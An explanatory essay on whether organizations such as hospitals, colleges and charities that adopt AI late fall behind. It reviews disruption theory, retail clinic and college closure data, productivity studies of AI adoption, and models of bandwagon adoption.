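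Christensen extended his theory to the social sector in a gentler form. In *Disruptive Innovation for Social Change* (2006), he, Baumann and colleagues advised donors to fund "catalytic innovations", which are simple, cheap services that are good enough for people whom established organizations ignore. One example was Apex Learning, which sold high schools online classes in subjects they could not offer. This advice about which newcomers to support gives an established charity no reason to think it will collapse.

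### Lepore's other argument

Lepore objected to applying the idea of disruption to such institutions at all. *Lepore on disruption* (Eric, 2014), a post on the academic blog Crooked Timber, quotes the passage in which she grants that public schools, universities, churches, museums and many hospitals have revenues and expenses, but denies that they are industries in the way disk-drive makers are. "People aren't disk drives," she wrote. Eric prefers this argument to her main one, though she spends little time on it. He suspects that many of her readers would have found a longer defense of public service tedious.

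One commenter under the post replied that churches have always displaced one another, often with the help of new technology, and saw no obvious reason why organizations of people should be immune. That is a fair answer to the claim that only businesses can be displaced. But church members can join another church, while people claiming unemployment benefits cannot switch to another agency. Lepore's objection is strongest where people cannot leave, and weak for a city hospital competing for knee replacement patients.

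Lepore and Christensen also disagree about the facts less than one might expect. The 2000 article describes many regulators, insurers and licensing boards that keep cheap newcomers out of medicine. Christensen wanted those barriers removed, while someone who shares Lepore's view might regard some of them as protection for patients. Either way, they make a hospital harder to disrupt than a disk-drive maker ever was.

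Lepore's objection also changes what counts as a loss. If a new clinic takes all of a hospital's minor cases and treats them well, the hospital loses income but the public benefits. A director whose job is to serve patients has reason to worry about that income if it pays for the emergency room, but not simply because someone else now does the work.

### Clinics in stores

Retailers have since tried to do what Christensen recommended. Walgreens paid more than $6 billion for a majority stake in VillageMD, a chain of primary care clinics, in 2021. It bought Summit Health and its urgent care chain CityMD for $8.9 billion in 2023, according to the American Hospital Association's *Walgreens, CVS and Walmart Scale Back on Health Care amid Financial Strain* (2024). By late 2024 Walgreens had closed 160 VillageMD clinics, about half the chain. The association represents hospitals, which compete with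 such clinics, but later events have supported its account.

LaPointe (2026) reported in *VillageMD sells 'substantially all' clinics in final Walgreens breakup* on December 1, 2026, that NewYork-Presbyterian, Northwell Health and others would take over the clinics. A day later, Hooke (2026) reported in *Northwell Health to acquire CityMD urgent care network* that Northwell would also buy CityMD. The buyers are large hospital systems, the kind of institution that Christensen expected newcomers to replace.

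Walmart had promised to disrupt health care with a national network of low-cost clinics. It closed all 51 clinics and its telehealth service, blaming low reimbursement and rising costs, according to pharmaphorum's *Walmart retreats from healthcare, closing clinics across US*.

The retail clinic sector as a whole has also shrunk. Ayers (2026), in *Retail Clinics Shrink By 33%*, counted 1,750 clinics inside American stores in May 2023 and 1,166 in June 2026. MinuteClinic is the largest remaining chain, with 805 sites, and the grocery company Kroger has another 170. Hospital systems are partners in 171 clinics, nearly all of those outside the two big chains. Kaiser Permanente, for example, runs the clinics in Target stores. Ayers works in the urgent care business, which competes with retail clinics, though a count of locations leaves little room for bias.

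Christensen's defenders could reply, with some justification, that insurers and regulators never gave the newcomers a fair chance. He had warned in 2000 that insurers would refuse to pay. But a hospital leader wants to know whether the rival will arrive, and the reason it didn't matters little for that question.

Amazon is one retailer that has not given up. *Amazon One Medical Expands On-Demand GLP-1 Care to 48 States* (Pennic, 2026) describes a service for weight-loss drug treatment that charges $39 for a chat consultation and $59 for a video one, with same-day delivery from Amazon's own pharmacy. This model needs no clinic in a store, so it avoids some of the costs that Walmart complained about.

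### Half of all colleges

Christensen's most famous forecast for the public and nonprofit world was about colleges. ListEdTech, a firm that tracks technology in education, records him saying in 2013 that in fifteen years "maybe half of the universities will be in bankruptcy, including the state schools". Asked in 2017 whether half would be bankrupt or closed within a decade, he said it might take nine years, or until 2026. He also made a milder forecast with Michael Horn of the Christensen Institute. In *Will half of all colleges really close in the next decade?*, Horn (2018) restates that forecast, which was that the bottom 25% of every tier would disappear or merge within 10 to 15 years of 2013.

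By 2020 the colleges that Christensen expected to suffer had barely moved. Newton, in *Ten Years In, We Are Still Nowhere Close To Massive College Closures*, compared federal counts for 2012–13 and 2019–20:

| Type of college | 2012–13 | 2019–20 |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 1,623 | 1,625 |
| Private nonprofit | 1,652 | 1,660 |
| For-profit | 1,451 | 697 |

In *The Innovative University* (2011), Christensen and Henry Eyring wrote that trends favored online educators, "particularly the for-profit ones". Horn says that he and Christensen never called for-profit colleges inherently disruptive or likely to succeed, and that their favorite examples were two nonprofits, Western Governors University and Southern New Hampshire University. That may be true of what Horn and Christensen wrote together, but it does not fit the book Christensen wrote with Eyring.

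In another count, ListEdTech found that 778 of 3,122 four-year institutions, or 24.9%, had closed since 2013. That share almost exactly matches Christensen's milder forecast, but the forecast was about the weakest quarter of every tier, while most of the closures were for-profit colleges and only 5% were public institutions. The count also includes 239 closures from 2016 alone, while no other year had many more than 90.

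At least 16 nonprofit colleges announced closures in 2025, the same number as in 2024, according to Times Higher Education's *The Colleges That Couldn't Survive 2025* (2025). Kelchen's *An Updated Look at the Financial Health of American Higher Education* covers 2,779 public and nonprofit colleges, so 16 closures is about 0.6% a year. At that rate, about 6% would close in ten years. The rate may rise, and The Hechinger Report's *More than a quarter of private colleges are at risk of closing* (2026) describes a much gloomier projection. But the prediction that half would fail by 2026 was far wrong.

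The College Investor, a personal finance site, found that nearly every college closing in 2026 had lost 30% to 70% of its students over the past decade, and that all of them relied heavily on tuition. Horn had said in 2018 that online rivals were only part of the reason for the forecast, along with heavy discounting, high fixed costs and a coming fall in the number of 18-year-olds. A small college in a region where the number of teenagers is falling can fail without being disrupted, and adopting new technology early will not reverse that decline.

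### Radiologists

Hinton's 2016 forecast about radiologists came with advice to stop training them. An American doctor needs at least five years of training after medical school to become a radiologist, so someone who started in 2016 could have qualified in 2021, just as Hinton expected the software to take over. If hospitals had followed his advice and cancelled those training places, they would have deepened the shortage that Zanos described, and nobody could have repaired the damage quickly.

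Hinton was much closer to the truth about what software could do than about jobs. Besides reading scans, radiologists decide which scan a patient needs, talk to surgeons and take responsibility for the report, and faster reading can lead doctors to order more scans. A correct forecast about a technology can therefore be a bad guide to how many people or institutions will be needed. Radiologists may still not be safe for the next ten years, since the models of 2026 are far stronger than those of 2016.

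### Why hospitals close

Hospitals do fail, and the way they earn money explains much of it. An American hospital has to staff its emergency room around the clock whether five patients arrive or fifty, so a hospital with few patients spreads the same cost over fewer bills. Private insurers also generally pay more for the same treatment than Medicaid, the public program for people with low incomes. A hospital in a poor, shrinking county therefore struggles with both low patient numbers and low payments, even if its software is modern.

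Recent failures fit this pattern. Olsen (2026), in *Clinic and physician practice bankruptcies spike in 2026 so far*, reports that the consultancy Gibbins Advisors names Medicaid cuts among the pressures behind the rise in bankruptcies. In Pennsylvania, the nonprofit Tenor Health bought a closed hospital in 2025 and tried to revive it. LaPointe (2026), in *Tenor Health’s Pennsylvania hospital turnaround ends in bankruptcy*, attributes the failure to inherited debt, unpaid bills and a lost license.

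Late adoption of technology is not among these causes. But news reports about bankruptcies give the immediate cause, and years of clumsy billing or scheduling could have led to a missed payment. To test whether late adoption contributes to closures, researchers would need to compare closure rates among similar hospitals that adopted technology early and late. For now, a hospital director who fears closure has better evidence for worrying about Medicaid than about falling behind on AI, and buying an AI system that does not work would add to the hospital's debt.

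### Chatbots as rivals

The best argument for the fear of disruption is that the next rival may be a chatbot rather than a clinic. People now ask chatbots about their health, legal troubles and feelings, and chatbots avoid most of the obstacles that defeated the retailers. They need no building or nurse, and their makers can sell them directly to the public, so no insurer has to agree to pay for each visit. They are also available at three in the morning, when many people would otherwise ask nobody.

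This looks a lot like what Christensen called a new market. The first users include people who could not afford a lawyer, could not get an appointment or were too embarrassed to call a helpline, and an established service may not notice them because they were never its clients. The product then improves. In 2000 Christensen expected cheap substitutes to start with the simplest illnesses and slowly move on to harder ones, but o1-preview was already matching physicians on emergency-room triage and managing cases, which belong near the top of his scale.

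Losing simple visits could hurt a hospital even if it keeps its most important work. If the hospital uses the surplus from those visits to fund intensive care, it would be left with the sickest patients and without the money that paid for their care. Christensen and colleagues anticipated this in 2000, when they wrote that there were not enough really sick people to sustain the old high-cost institutions.

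Nonprofits that mainly give information are even more exposed. A legal advice line or a helpline for new parents offers much the same thing as a chatbot, whereas a food bank does not. A chatbot can help someone fill in a benefits claim but cannot grant it, and better advice may well bring the benefits office more claims.

Heavy chatbot use does not prove that people are leaving existing services. Someone who asks a chatbot about a lump may skip the doctor, or may go sooner because the answer alarmed them. A hospital or a charity can find out which is happening by asking new patients or callers where they went first and tracking whether the number of simple cases falls.

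If the number of cases does fall, the right response depends on whether the chatbot is serving people well. A helpline that loses callers because the chatbot answers them well can move its staff to harder cases. If the answers are bad, the helpline has a reason to offer something more reliable. Its own chatbot would not be more reliable if it were built in a hurry and never tested on people in distress.

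## Do organizations that adopt AI late fall behind?

People who warn against adopting AI late usually mean that an organization slow to use AI in its own work will do worse than one that started early. This is different from the risk of losing callers to a chatbot, which a helpline can face whether or not it uses AI itself. Economists have begun to test the claim about late adoption on companies, and marketing researchers tested a similar claim about new products decades ago.

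### Being first to market

Marketing researchers once thought that the first company to sell a new kind of product usually kept a large market share for a long time. Much of their evidence came from a database in which managers described their own businesses, and in which pioneers had an average market share of 29%. Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, pointed out two flaws in the database. It left out pioneers that had gone out of business, and too many of the surviving firms called themselves pioneers. 52% of them did, including several rivals in the same market.

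Golder and Tellis relied instead on reports written while each market was forming, drawing on 450 articles and 125 books. They identified the first firm to sell the product in each of 36 categories and found that 47% of those firms had failed, meaning their brand had disappeared from the market. The pioneers' average market share was 10% when failures were counted as zero and 19% among the survivors alone, so leaving out the failures almost doubled the apparent reward for being first.

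Only four of the 36 pioneers still led their markets. MITS sold the first personal computer in 1975, six years before IBM, and Chux sold disposable diapers eleven years before Pampers. Xerox entered the office copier business in 1959, after most of the 30 or so companies that made copying machines, though many people think of Xerox as the pioneer.

The firms that led each market as it began to grow did much better than the pioneers. On average they entered 13 years after the pioneer, only 8% of them failed, and their average market share was 28%. Golder and Tellis suggest that a firm might let others explore a new market and enter once it has learned from them. But they picked these firms for being in the lead, which excludes late entrants that never took the lead. The comparison therefore shows that latecomers can win, but it doesn't show that waiting improves a firm's chances. Golder and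 Tellis also measured market share rather than profit, and they acknowledge that some pioneers may have earned a good return before failing.

Being first can help if a pioneer ties up scarce suppliers or if switching would be expensive for its customers. It seems to help less where technology changes quickly. Pioneers failed in 67% of the durable-goods categories and 28% of the others, a gap that Golder and Tellis attribute to faster technological change in durables. Researchers later found that network effects, which make a product more useful as more people use it, tended to shorten pioneers' survival but lengthened it for radical or technologically complex products. In a later book excerpt on MarketingProfs, Tellis and Golder warned that the urge to be first often leads companies to rush out "incomplete, inferior, and flawed products".

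A hospital that adopts AI is normally buying a product, though, so adopting late doesn't mean having to win customers from established rivals, as it does for a company that launches a product late. By then, earlier customers have also found some of the faults. Switching costs can even hurt the early buyer, who may have signed a long contract for a tool that is soon out of date. The early buyer's advantage is practice, and its value depends on how AI affects the organizations that use it.

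### Why adopters would look better even if AI did nothing

Suppose a region has ten large hospitals with profit margins of 6% and ten small ones with margins of 2%, and that AI has no effect on any of them. The large hospitals have more money and technical staff, so eight of them adopt AI, while only two of the small ones do. The adopters' average margin is (8 × 6% + 2 × 2%) / 10 = 5.2%, and the non-adopters' is (2 × 6% + 8 × 2%) / 10 = 2.8%. A vendor could truthfully report that hospitals with AI earn nearly twice the margin of hospitals without it, even though buying AI would not raise a small hospital's margin.

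Economists call this problem selection. In the example, comparing hospitals of the same size solves it, but real hospitals also differ in ways nobody has measured. Researchers therefore often measure how much each organization changed after adopting and subtract the change over the same period among organizations that had not adopted. This method, difference-in-differences, fails if the adopters were already improving faster. Suppose the large hospitals' margins were going to rise by one point anyway and the small ones' were going to stay the same. The adopters' average would then rise by 0.8 points and the non-adopters' by 0.2, and researchers using this method would wrongly attribute the 0.6-point difference to AI.

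Studies of AI adoption often find selection, meaning that the people or firms that adopt AI were already more productive. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company and found that early adopters of AI had been nearly two standard deviations more productive than their colleagues before they adopted it. In France, Calvino and Fontanelli found that firms using AI are more productive mostly because productive firms are the ones that adopt it, according to *AI Innovation and Firm Performance in the Medical Device Industry* (2026). The exception was firms that develop their own AI, which few charities or rural hospitals can afford to do.

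Selection can also hide a real gain from AI. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) compares large American companies from 2016 to 2025 and finds that those using AI more deeply did not consistently have higher revenue per employee. One explanation it gives is that, outside the technology sector, AI may appeal more to companies with less productive employees. If so, AI could be helping those companies even though their revenue per employee is no higher than that of other companies.

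### A dip before the gain

McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, worked with the US Census Bureau to measure AI use by American manufacturers in 2017 and 2021. They found a J-curve, in which productivity falls after adoption and rises later. An increase of one standard deviation in their index of AI use was associated with 1.33% lower total factor productivity (output relative to all inputs). The estimated loss grew to about 44% when they used a statistical method designed to correct for selection. They caution that the 44% figure applies to businesses whose decision to adopt depended on having enough AI expertise, and not to digitally advanced firms.

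Adopting plants accumulated more half-finished goods, invested in more robots and shed workers. Older plants were hurt most, and about half of their productivity loss came from giving up management practices that had worked well, such as regular reviews of performance and set procedures for tracing the cause of a problem. Hospitals depend on similar routines, and a new tool that disrupts them could do harm even if its predictions are accurate.

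After the dip, early adopters grew faster on average. Among younger plants, heavier AI use was associated with about 2% more growth in labor productivity between 2017 and 2021. Among firms of all ages, it was associated with 0.8% growth in employment over four years in which employment across the sector fell by 1.5%. This is some of the best evidence for the warning against adopting late.

McElheran and colleagues report the growth figures "conditional on survival", so the figures leave out any firm that the dip put out of business, much as the old marketing database left out failed pioneers. Some of the faster growth after a loss may also be catching up. For example, a plant that loses 10% of its productivity and then grows by 3% a year needs more than five years to overtake a rival that lost nothing and grows by 1% a year. McElheran and colleagues could not determine when the gains from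 AI overtook the losses.

In *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues studied more than 12,000 companies in the European Union and the United States. They conclude that adopting AI raises labor productivity by 4% without an initial dip. The gains were mostly in medium and large firms, and adoption led to no loss of jobs in the short run. To deal with selection, they estimated each European firm's exposure to AI from the adoption rates of similar American firms, which the European firm's own success is unlikely to have influenced. This method assumes that American adoption rates are related to European productivity only through AI. If the same kinds of firm were thriving on both continents for some other reason, the 4% estimate would be too high.

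Babina and co-authors, cited in *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), also linked AI investment at large listed companies to more product innovation and higher company value. A company with thin margins might well worry about a rival with a 4% advantage, but a difference of that size would not make most organizations obsolete.

### What executives and payroll records show

Yotzov and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Although 69% of the firms used AI, about nine in ten executives said it had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. On average, they expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut jobs by 0.7% over the next three years. If they are right, a company that ignored AI for three more years would end up only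 slightly less productive than average. They could easily be wrong, since few people have a good record of forecasting AI.

Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, asked 734 American finance executives how AI had changed their company's revenue and headcount. The answers imply that AI raised revenue per employee by 0.6% in 2025, and the executives expected about 1.8% in 2026. They gave higher figures when asked directly about productivity. Baslandze and colleagues think revenue is lagging behind real improvements, which is plausible, but the executives may also be overestimating how much AI helps. In a trial by METR, an organization that measures AI's abilities, experienced programmers took 19% longer with early-2025 AI tools but believed the tools had made them faster, as Dubach recounts in *93% of Developers Use AI Coding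 Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved*.

The same executives gave Baslandze and colleagues figures on AI spending, which help show how hard it is to catch up. Small firms spend about two-thirds of their AI budgets on running costs such as subscriptions, services and training, and the median small firm expected to spend $12,500 on AI in 2026. An organization that rents its AI can start a year later than its rivals, but its staff will have a year less practice.

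*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) has better data on workers than any survey of executives. It links a late-2024 survey of 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces to government records of pay and hours. The workers came from 11 occupations in which chatbots should be especially useful, including teachers, office clerks, lawyers and software developers. The data rule out an average effect of more than 2% on chatbot users' earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release. They also rule out an effect that large for daily users and, according to the abstract under the paper's earlier title, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, for early adopters.

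Workplaces that encouraged chatbots also had the same patterns of hiring and departures as those that did not. This is somewhat reassuring for employers who fear losing good staff to workplaces with better AI, at least for 2024. However, the earnings of people who changed occupation after adopting chatbots grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed workers. There were too few of these people to affect the average, but Humlum and Vestergaard think such changes of occupation could become more important.

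Pay is also a poor measure of public service. A teacher who prepares lessons in half the time doesn't earn more for it, and 85% of chatbot users said they spent the time they saved on other parts of their job. Some of that time may have helped pupils without affecting payroll records.

### More code, but far fewer extra releases

The difference between doing more work and delivering more is easiest to see in software development, because programmers' tools record nearly every step. The company that He and colleagues studied had unlimited budgets for AI tools. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling pull requests per engineer. Pull requests are proposed code changes that colleagues review before adding them to the product. The average rose from 21.2 a month per active developer in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

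He and colleagues attribute roughly a 1.5-fold increase to the developers' own adoption and use of AI. The rest of the increase occurred among all developers at the same time, and the researchers cannot tell how much of it AI caused. Changes were larger than before, and developers did not later reverse a greater share of them, so the gain does not appear to be padding.

The company's human review did not keep up. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, while the share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68% and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. The company filled the gap with AI reviewers, and nobody yet knows what faults they missed, because He and colleagues had no data on defects or outages. A hospital that let human review fall in the same way would risk missing faults that could harm patients.

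Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. With all three generations of tools combined, they found large increases in early stages of the work and much smaller ones in later stages:

| Measure of output | Level after adopting all three kinds of tool (1 = before) |
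|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large app marketplaces. New apps became more common, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. The researchers cannot tell whether the extra apps are poor or whether people need time to find them. Their data don't cover the internal software that a hospital or an agency would build.

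They attribute the pattern to the human work that remains at each stage, such as reviewing changes and deciding what to release. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and this work is 0.25, where zero would mean that neither could replace the other at all.

In a simplified version of their model, output is Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3), where A is the code that AI helps to write and H is the human work of checking it. Both start at 1, and the exponent −3 comes from (0.25 − 1) / 0.25. Doubling A raises output by only 21%, and even an unlimited amount of code raises it by no more than 26% unless people also do more checking. The equal weights are an assumption, and different weights would change the limit but not remove it.

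If AI drafts a benefits office's decisions in a tenth of the time but a caseworker still has to check each file, claimants will not get their money ten times faster. An office that counts drafts could believe it is far ahead of one that started later, even though its claimants wait almost as long.

Practice with AI seems to help. In He and colleagues' data, a developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept rising as they used it more. By the ninth month, the heaviest users had roughly tripled their output and light users had gained nothing, though the heaviest users may just have been more productive people. The average gain was 1.32-fold after three months, 1.27-fold after six and 1.41-fold after nine. It should have climbed much faster if the gap between adopters and everyone else were widening exponentially, as the Fast Company writer predicts.

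### Hospitals and public agencies

None of these studies compares hospitals that adopted AI early with similar hospitals that adopted it late. McElheran and colleagues studied manufacturers, Yotzov and colleagues surveyed businesses, and Baslandze and colleagues left out government. Among the workers studied, the Danish teachers and clerks come closest to public service. A public-sector study by Stray and co-authors, cited by He and colleagues, followed programmers using the coding assistant GitHub Copilot and found no significant change.

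To test directly whether late adopters fall behind, researchers would have to follow hospitals for several years and record their operating margins, patient outcomes, and how many nurses and doctors leave. They would need to match hospitals on size and patients' insurance, and date the adoption of each tool separately, because a hospital may adopt a sepsis model early and software that writes up appointments late. For a benefits office, they would measure how long claimants wait and how often appeals overturn its decisions. Clinical trials test only whether a particular tool helps patients. A hospital that buys a good tool late can still benefit from it, though the patients it treats in the meantime do not.

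The company studies give some idea of what a direct test might find. Hospitals are often old, usually buy their AI from vendors and tend to run old software, and companies with those traits gained the least. Among the American manufacturers, older plants lost the most. At the company He and colleagues studied, adopting AI raised output by 44% in code projects created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. According to *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026), a study of French firms found that AI made productivity growth more volatile, mainly among firms that bought AI instead of developing it. A bad year would do more harm to a rural hospital with little cash in reserve than to a profitable company.

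Large hospitals have an advantage, since Aldasoro and colleagues found the biggest gains in medium and large firms. Hospital chains may also be able to learn a good deal by trying a tool in one hospital first. McElheran and colleagues estimate that plants without AI were about 40% more productive if other plants in the same firm used it, though that effect is suspiciously large.

### Older tools and newer ones

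Nearly all of this evidence comes from weaker AI than organizations can buy in late 2026. The manufacturing data predate ChatGPT, and the Danish records stop in December 2024. Only the studies of programmers reach well into 2026, and they show how quickly a result can go out of date. Demirer and colleagues found that autocomplete, the oldest kind of tool, raised commits by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the programmer brought the increase to 140%, and agents that work alone brought it to 180%. Releases rose by 10% with autocomplete and by 30% with all three.

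METR's finding that AI slowed programmers by 19% has the same weakness, and Dubach reports that METR's later estimates were inconclusive about how much programmers now gain from AI. A null result from 2024 is therefore not a reliable forecast for hospital leaders of what AI will do in 2027.

Rapid progress does not necessarily favor early adopters, because late adopters start with a better model. For example, He and colleagues found no significant change in the gap between developers already using AI and non-users when three new models came out. But only 36 developers were still working without AI after the last release, so the estimate is imprecise, and non-users may have benefited from the company's AI reviewers. Demirer and colleagues did find that the gains from AI rose when major models launched.

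Much depends on whether newer models can also check the work. Demirer and colleagues expect the limit on releases to ease if AI writes code that needs less review or takes over later stages of the work. Gains could then come quickly, and organizations with orderly records and trained staff would be better placed to benefit. *AI adoption, productivity and employment* reports that investment in software, data and training complements AI. A hospital can make those investments without letting an untested tool affect patient care.

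## How does fear of falling behind lead an organization to buy AI?

The company studies give leaders some reason to expect gains from AI but little reason to panic over a year's delay. Leaders may hurry anyway because they see other organizations adopting it. This bandwagon pressure comes from the number of adopters, regardless of the evidence about the tool itself. Researchers have studied it for decades, mostly in older innovations such as quality programs and surgical robots.

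### Why organizations copy one another

Organizations in the same field tend to grow alike, even as each tries to improve in its own way. DiMaggio and Powell (2000; first published 1983) trace this to three processes in *The iron cage revisited*. In the mimetic process, an organization that is unsure what to do copies others that seem to know. Coercive pressure comes from those the organization depends on, such as a government or a funder. Normative pressure comes from the professions, whose members learn the same methods in training and carry them from job to job.

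Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Unlocking the "Iron Cage" of Corporate Conformity* gives the example of WNET, New York's public television station, during the Reagan years. Washington had cut the government funding the station relied on, and WNET had to conform because it could not risk upsetting its critics there. Consultants were advising the station at the time, and DiMaggio and Powell identify consulting firms as a separate source of conformity.

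A hospital choosing AI can feel all of these pressures. A chief executive who can't tell whether a sepsis model works may look at what the nearest teaching hospital bought. *Evolving Perceptions and Attitudes to Adopting Generative AI in Professional Settings* describes interviews over six months with senior hospital leaders in China, where government policy and competition push hospitals to digitize quickly. At first, fewer than half of the leaders could correctly describe generative AI and its possible uses. They learned about it from media reports, peers, professional conventions and their own AI projects, and they generally supported adopting it.

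Copying other hospitals is often sensible. If nine hospitals have each tested a tool and then bought it, the tenth has good reason to think it works. But if each hospital after the first bought the tool because the earlier ones did, all nine purchases may rest on a single test. A director can tell the two situations apart only by asking each hospital what it measured before it bought.

Eric Abrahamson, a management professor at Columbia, argues in his account of management fashion that consultants, business schools and the business press persuade managers that a technique is the modern, rational way to run an organization, and that managers adopt it partly to look modern and rational. Rosenkopf and Abrahamson (1999), in *Modeling Reputational and Informational Influences in Threshold Models of Bandwagon Innovation Diffusion*, mention quality circles, small groups of workers who meet to discuss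 how to improve their own work. Quality circles spread widely through American firms in the 1980s, along with a wave of popular articles about them, though their value was doubtful.

In GX Foundry's *AI is a tool, not a mission*, a post from around mid-2024, a county government employee in Ohio described a conference in Columbus where speakers promised that AI would change public service but gave no examples of finished projects. The employee complained that one speaker, from Deloitte, was there to sell consulting contracts. The employee guessed that fear of missing out was the biggest reason for the excitement, but added that public servants will always look into a way to improve a service without a bigger payroll. That second motive would exist even without warnings about obsolescence.

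### The fear of being the one who stayed out

*Institutional and competitive bandwagons* (1993), by Abrahamson and Lori Rosenkopf, distinguishes institutional pressure, the fear of looking different from the many organizations that have adopted, from competitive pressure, the fear of performing below average if many rivals adopt and profit.

Fear of falling behind competitors can make a bad bet attractive. Suppose ten hospitals are considering the same tool, which will work either for all of them or for none. It has a one-in-five chance of earning each buyer $500,000 and a four-in-five chance of losing each buyer $200,000, so on average a buyer loses $60,000. If the tool works, a hospital that didn't buy it ends up $50,000 below the average of the ten when only one rival bought it, and $450,000 below when all nine did.

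Buying the tool would keep the hospital level with the others whether the tool worked or failed. Not buying it would leave the hospital $180,000 above the average if the tool failed, which is four times as likely as success, but a board may not give a director much credit for avoiding a loss that other hospitals made. A director whose board compares hospitals therefore now has a reason to buy the tool, even though it is no better than before.

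Institutional pressure explains how a warning about rivals can move an organization that has none. A benefits office can't lose its claimants to a competitor, but its director answers to lawmakers who may ask why a neighboring state has an AI assistant and theirs does not. A charity's director may get the same question from a donor. *Making Sense of AI Limitations* (2025) reports an interview in which someone described stakeholders pointing to a competitor's AI project and asking what the organization was doing. The interviewee saw competition as pushing companies toward AI and would have preferred them to look for good uses themselves.

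### A cascade among ten hospitals

Abrahamson and Rosenkopf turned the idea into a formula, which their 1999 article restates. An organization adopts when B = I + (A × n) is greater than zero. I is the organization's own estimate of what the innovation will earn, n is the number of organizations that have already adopted, and A is the ambiguity of the returns, meaning how hard it is to tell what the innovation is worth. When A is zero, an organization relies only on its own estimate. The larger A is, the more each earlier adoption adds to B.

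Suppose ten hospitals are considering an AI tool, and each earlier purchase adds $20,000 to the tool's apparent value. Hospital 1 expects a small gain and the other nine expect losses. The amounts are in thousands of dollars.

| Hospital | Own estimate (I) | Earlier buyers (n) | Bandwagon pressure (20 × n) | Total (B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | −10 | 1 | 20 | 10 |
| 3 | −30 | 2 | 40 | 10 |
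| 4 | −50 | 3 | 60 | 10 |
| 5 | −70 | 4 | 80 | 10 |
| 6 | −90 | 5 | 100 | 10 |
| 7 | −110 | 6 | 120 | 10 |
| 8 | −130 | 7 | 140 | 10 |
| 9 | −150 | 8 | 160 | 10 |
| 10 | −170 | 9 | 180 | 10 |

All ten buy the tool, although their own estimates add up to a loss of $800,000. Hospital 10 would have refused it at the start.

Small changes can stop the cascade. If Hospital 4 had expected to lose $70,000 instead of $50,000, the pressure from three earlier buyers would not have been enough, and no hospital after Hospital 3 would have bought. A good trial could also stop the cascade by making the returns clearer. If each earlier purchase then added only $12,000 of pressure, Hospital 2 would still buy, but Hospital 3 would not, because the $24,000 of pressure on it would be less than its expected loss of $30,000.

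Rosenkopf and Abrahamson (1999) simulated groups of 20 organizations in which the average member expected a loss from adopting. Their model gave more weight to adoptions by organizations with good reputations, and bandwagons spread furthest when the most reputable organizations were also the keenest to begin with. This seems to be true of hospitals and generative AI. Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, found that 54% of major teaching hospitals were using it in 2024, compared with 26% of nonteaching hospitals. A small hospital that buys the same tool as a famous one usually lacks the analysts to check whether it works.

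Rosenkopf and Abrahamson also modeled later adopters who learn, after a delay, how much earlier ones gained or lost. Bandwagons towards unprofitable innovations still occurred. In this version A, which measures how hard an innovation is to judge, runs from 0 to 1, and the results of earlier adopters get a weight of 1 − A, so failures count less when an innovation is harder to judge. The delay matters too, because a hospital may need a year to notice that a tool is failing, and others can buy it in the meantime.

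Abrahamson and Rosenkopf assumed bandwagon pressure and worked out its consequences, so their model shows that a cascade could happen but is not evidence that any real purchase was part of one. They also treated the extra value that comes from others' adoption as an illusion, but some of it can be real. A tool that many hospitals use may get better vendor support, and new nurses may already know how to use it.

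### Quality programs and surgical robots

Rosenkopf and Abrahamson describe a 1974 study by Richard Rumelt of the multidivisional structure, in which a company gives each line of business its own division. The structure solved problems that came with diversifying. From the 1940s to the 1960s, the companies that diversified were the ones that adopted it. After that the link disappeared, which suggests that later companies had other reasons for adopting it. Researchers have found the same shift in the adoption of several other innovations.

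One of those innovations was total quality management, a system for improving an organization's work by measuring it constantly and involving all the staff. Westphal, Gulati and Shortell (1997), in *Customization Or Conformity?*, studied it in more than 2,700 American hospitals. Early adopters adapted it to their own needs to become more efficient. Later adopters gained legitimacy by using the standard version. Looking well run may help a hospital recruit doctors or borrow money, but it doesn't make patients safer.

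These studies complicate the idea that fear makes organizations adopt too soon. The first organizations to adopt had problems to solve, and conformity mattered more for later adopters. If AI follows the same pattern, bandwagon pressure will fall mostly on hospitals that adopt after the first wave. Their purchases can still be premature, because a hospital that buys in the fourth year without staff to monitor the tool is no better prepared than one that did the same in the first.

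Surgical robots are a closer parallel to AI because they were expensive and hospitals bought them before there was good evidence that they improved results. In *Are hospitals "keeping up with the Joneses"?*, Li, Gail and colleagues followed 554 hospitals in seven states that performed radical prostatectomy, an operation to remove a cancerous prostate. By the end of 2008, 134 had bought a robot. A hospital whose nearest neighbor already owned one had 1.71 times the odds of buying its own, after adjustment for size, surgical volume, teaching status and urban location. The confidence interval ran from 1.07 to 2.72, so the effect may have been slight.

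*Factors associated with adoption of robotic surgical technology in US hospitals* (Barbash, Friedman and colleagues, 2014) also found that hospitals were more likely to buy a robot when more of the other local hospitals had one. *Effect of regional hospital competition and hospital financial status* (Wright, Tergas and colleagues) covered 221,637 operations at 1,370 hospitals in 2010 and 2011. Patients having their prostate removed were 2.64 times as likely to have robotic surgery in highly competitive markets as in noncompetitive ones. But competition made no difference among hospitals that already used robots, so it seems to have affected whether hospitals bought a robot but not how much they used it.

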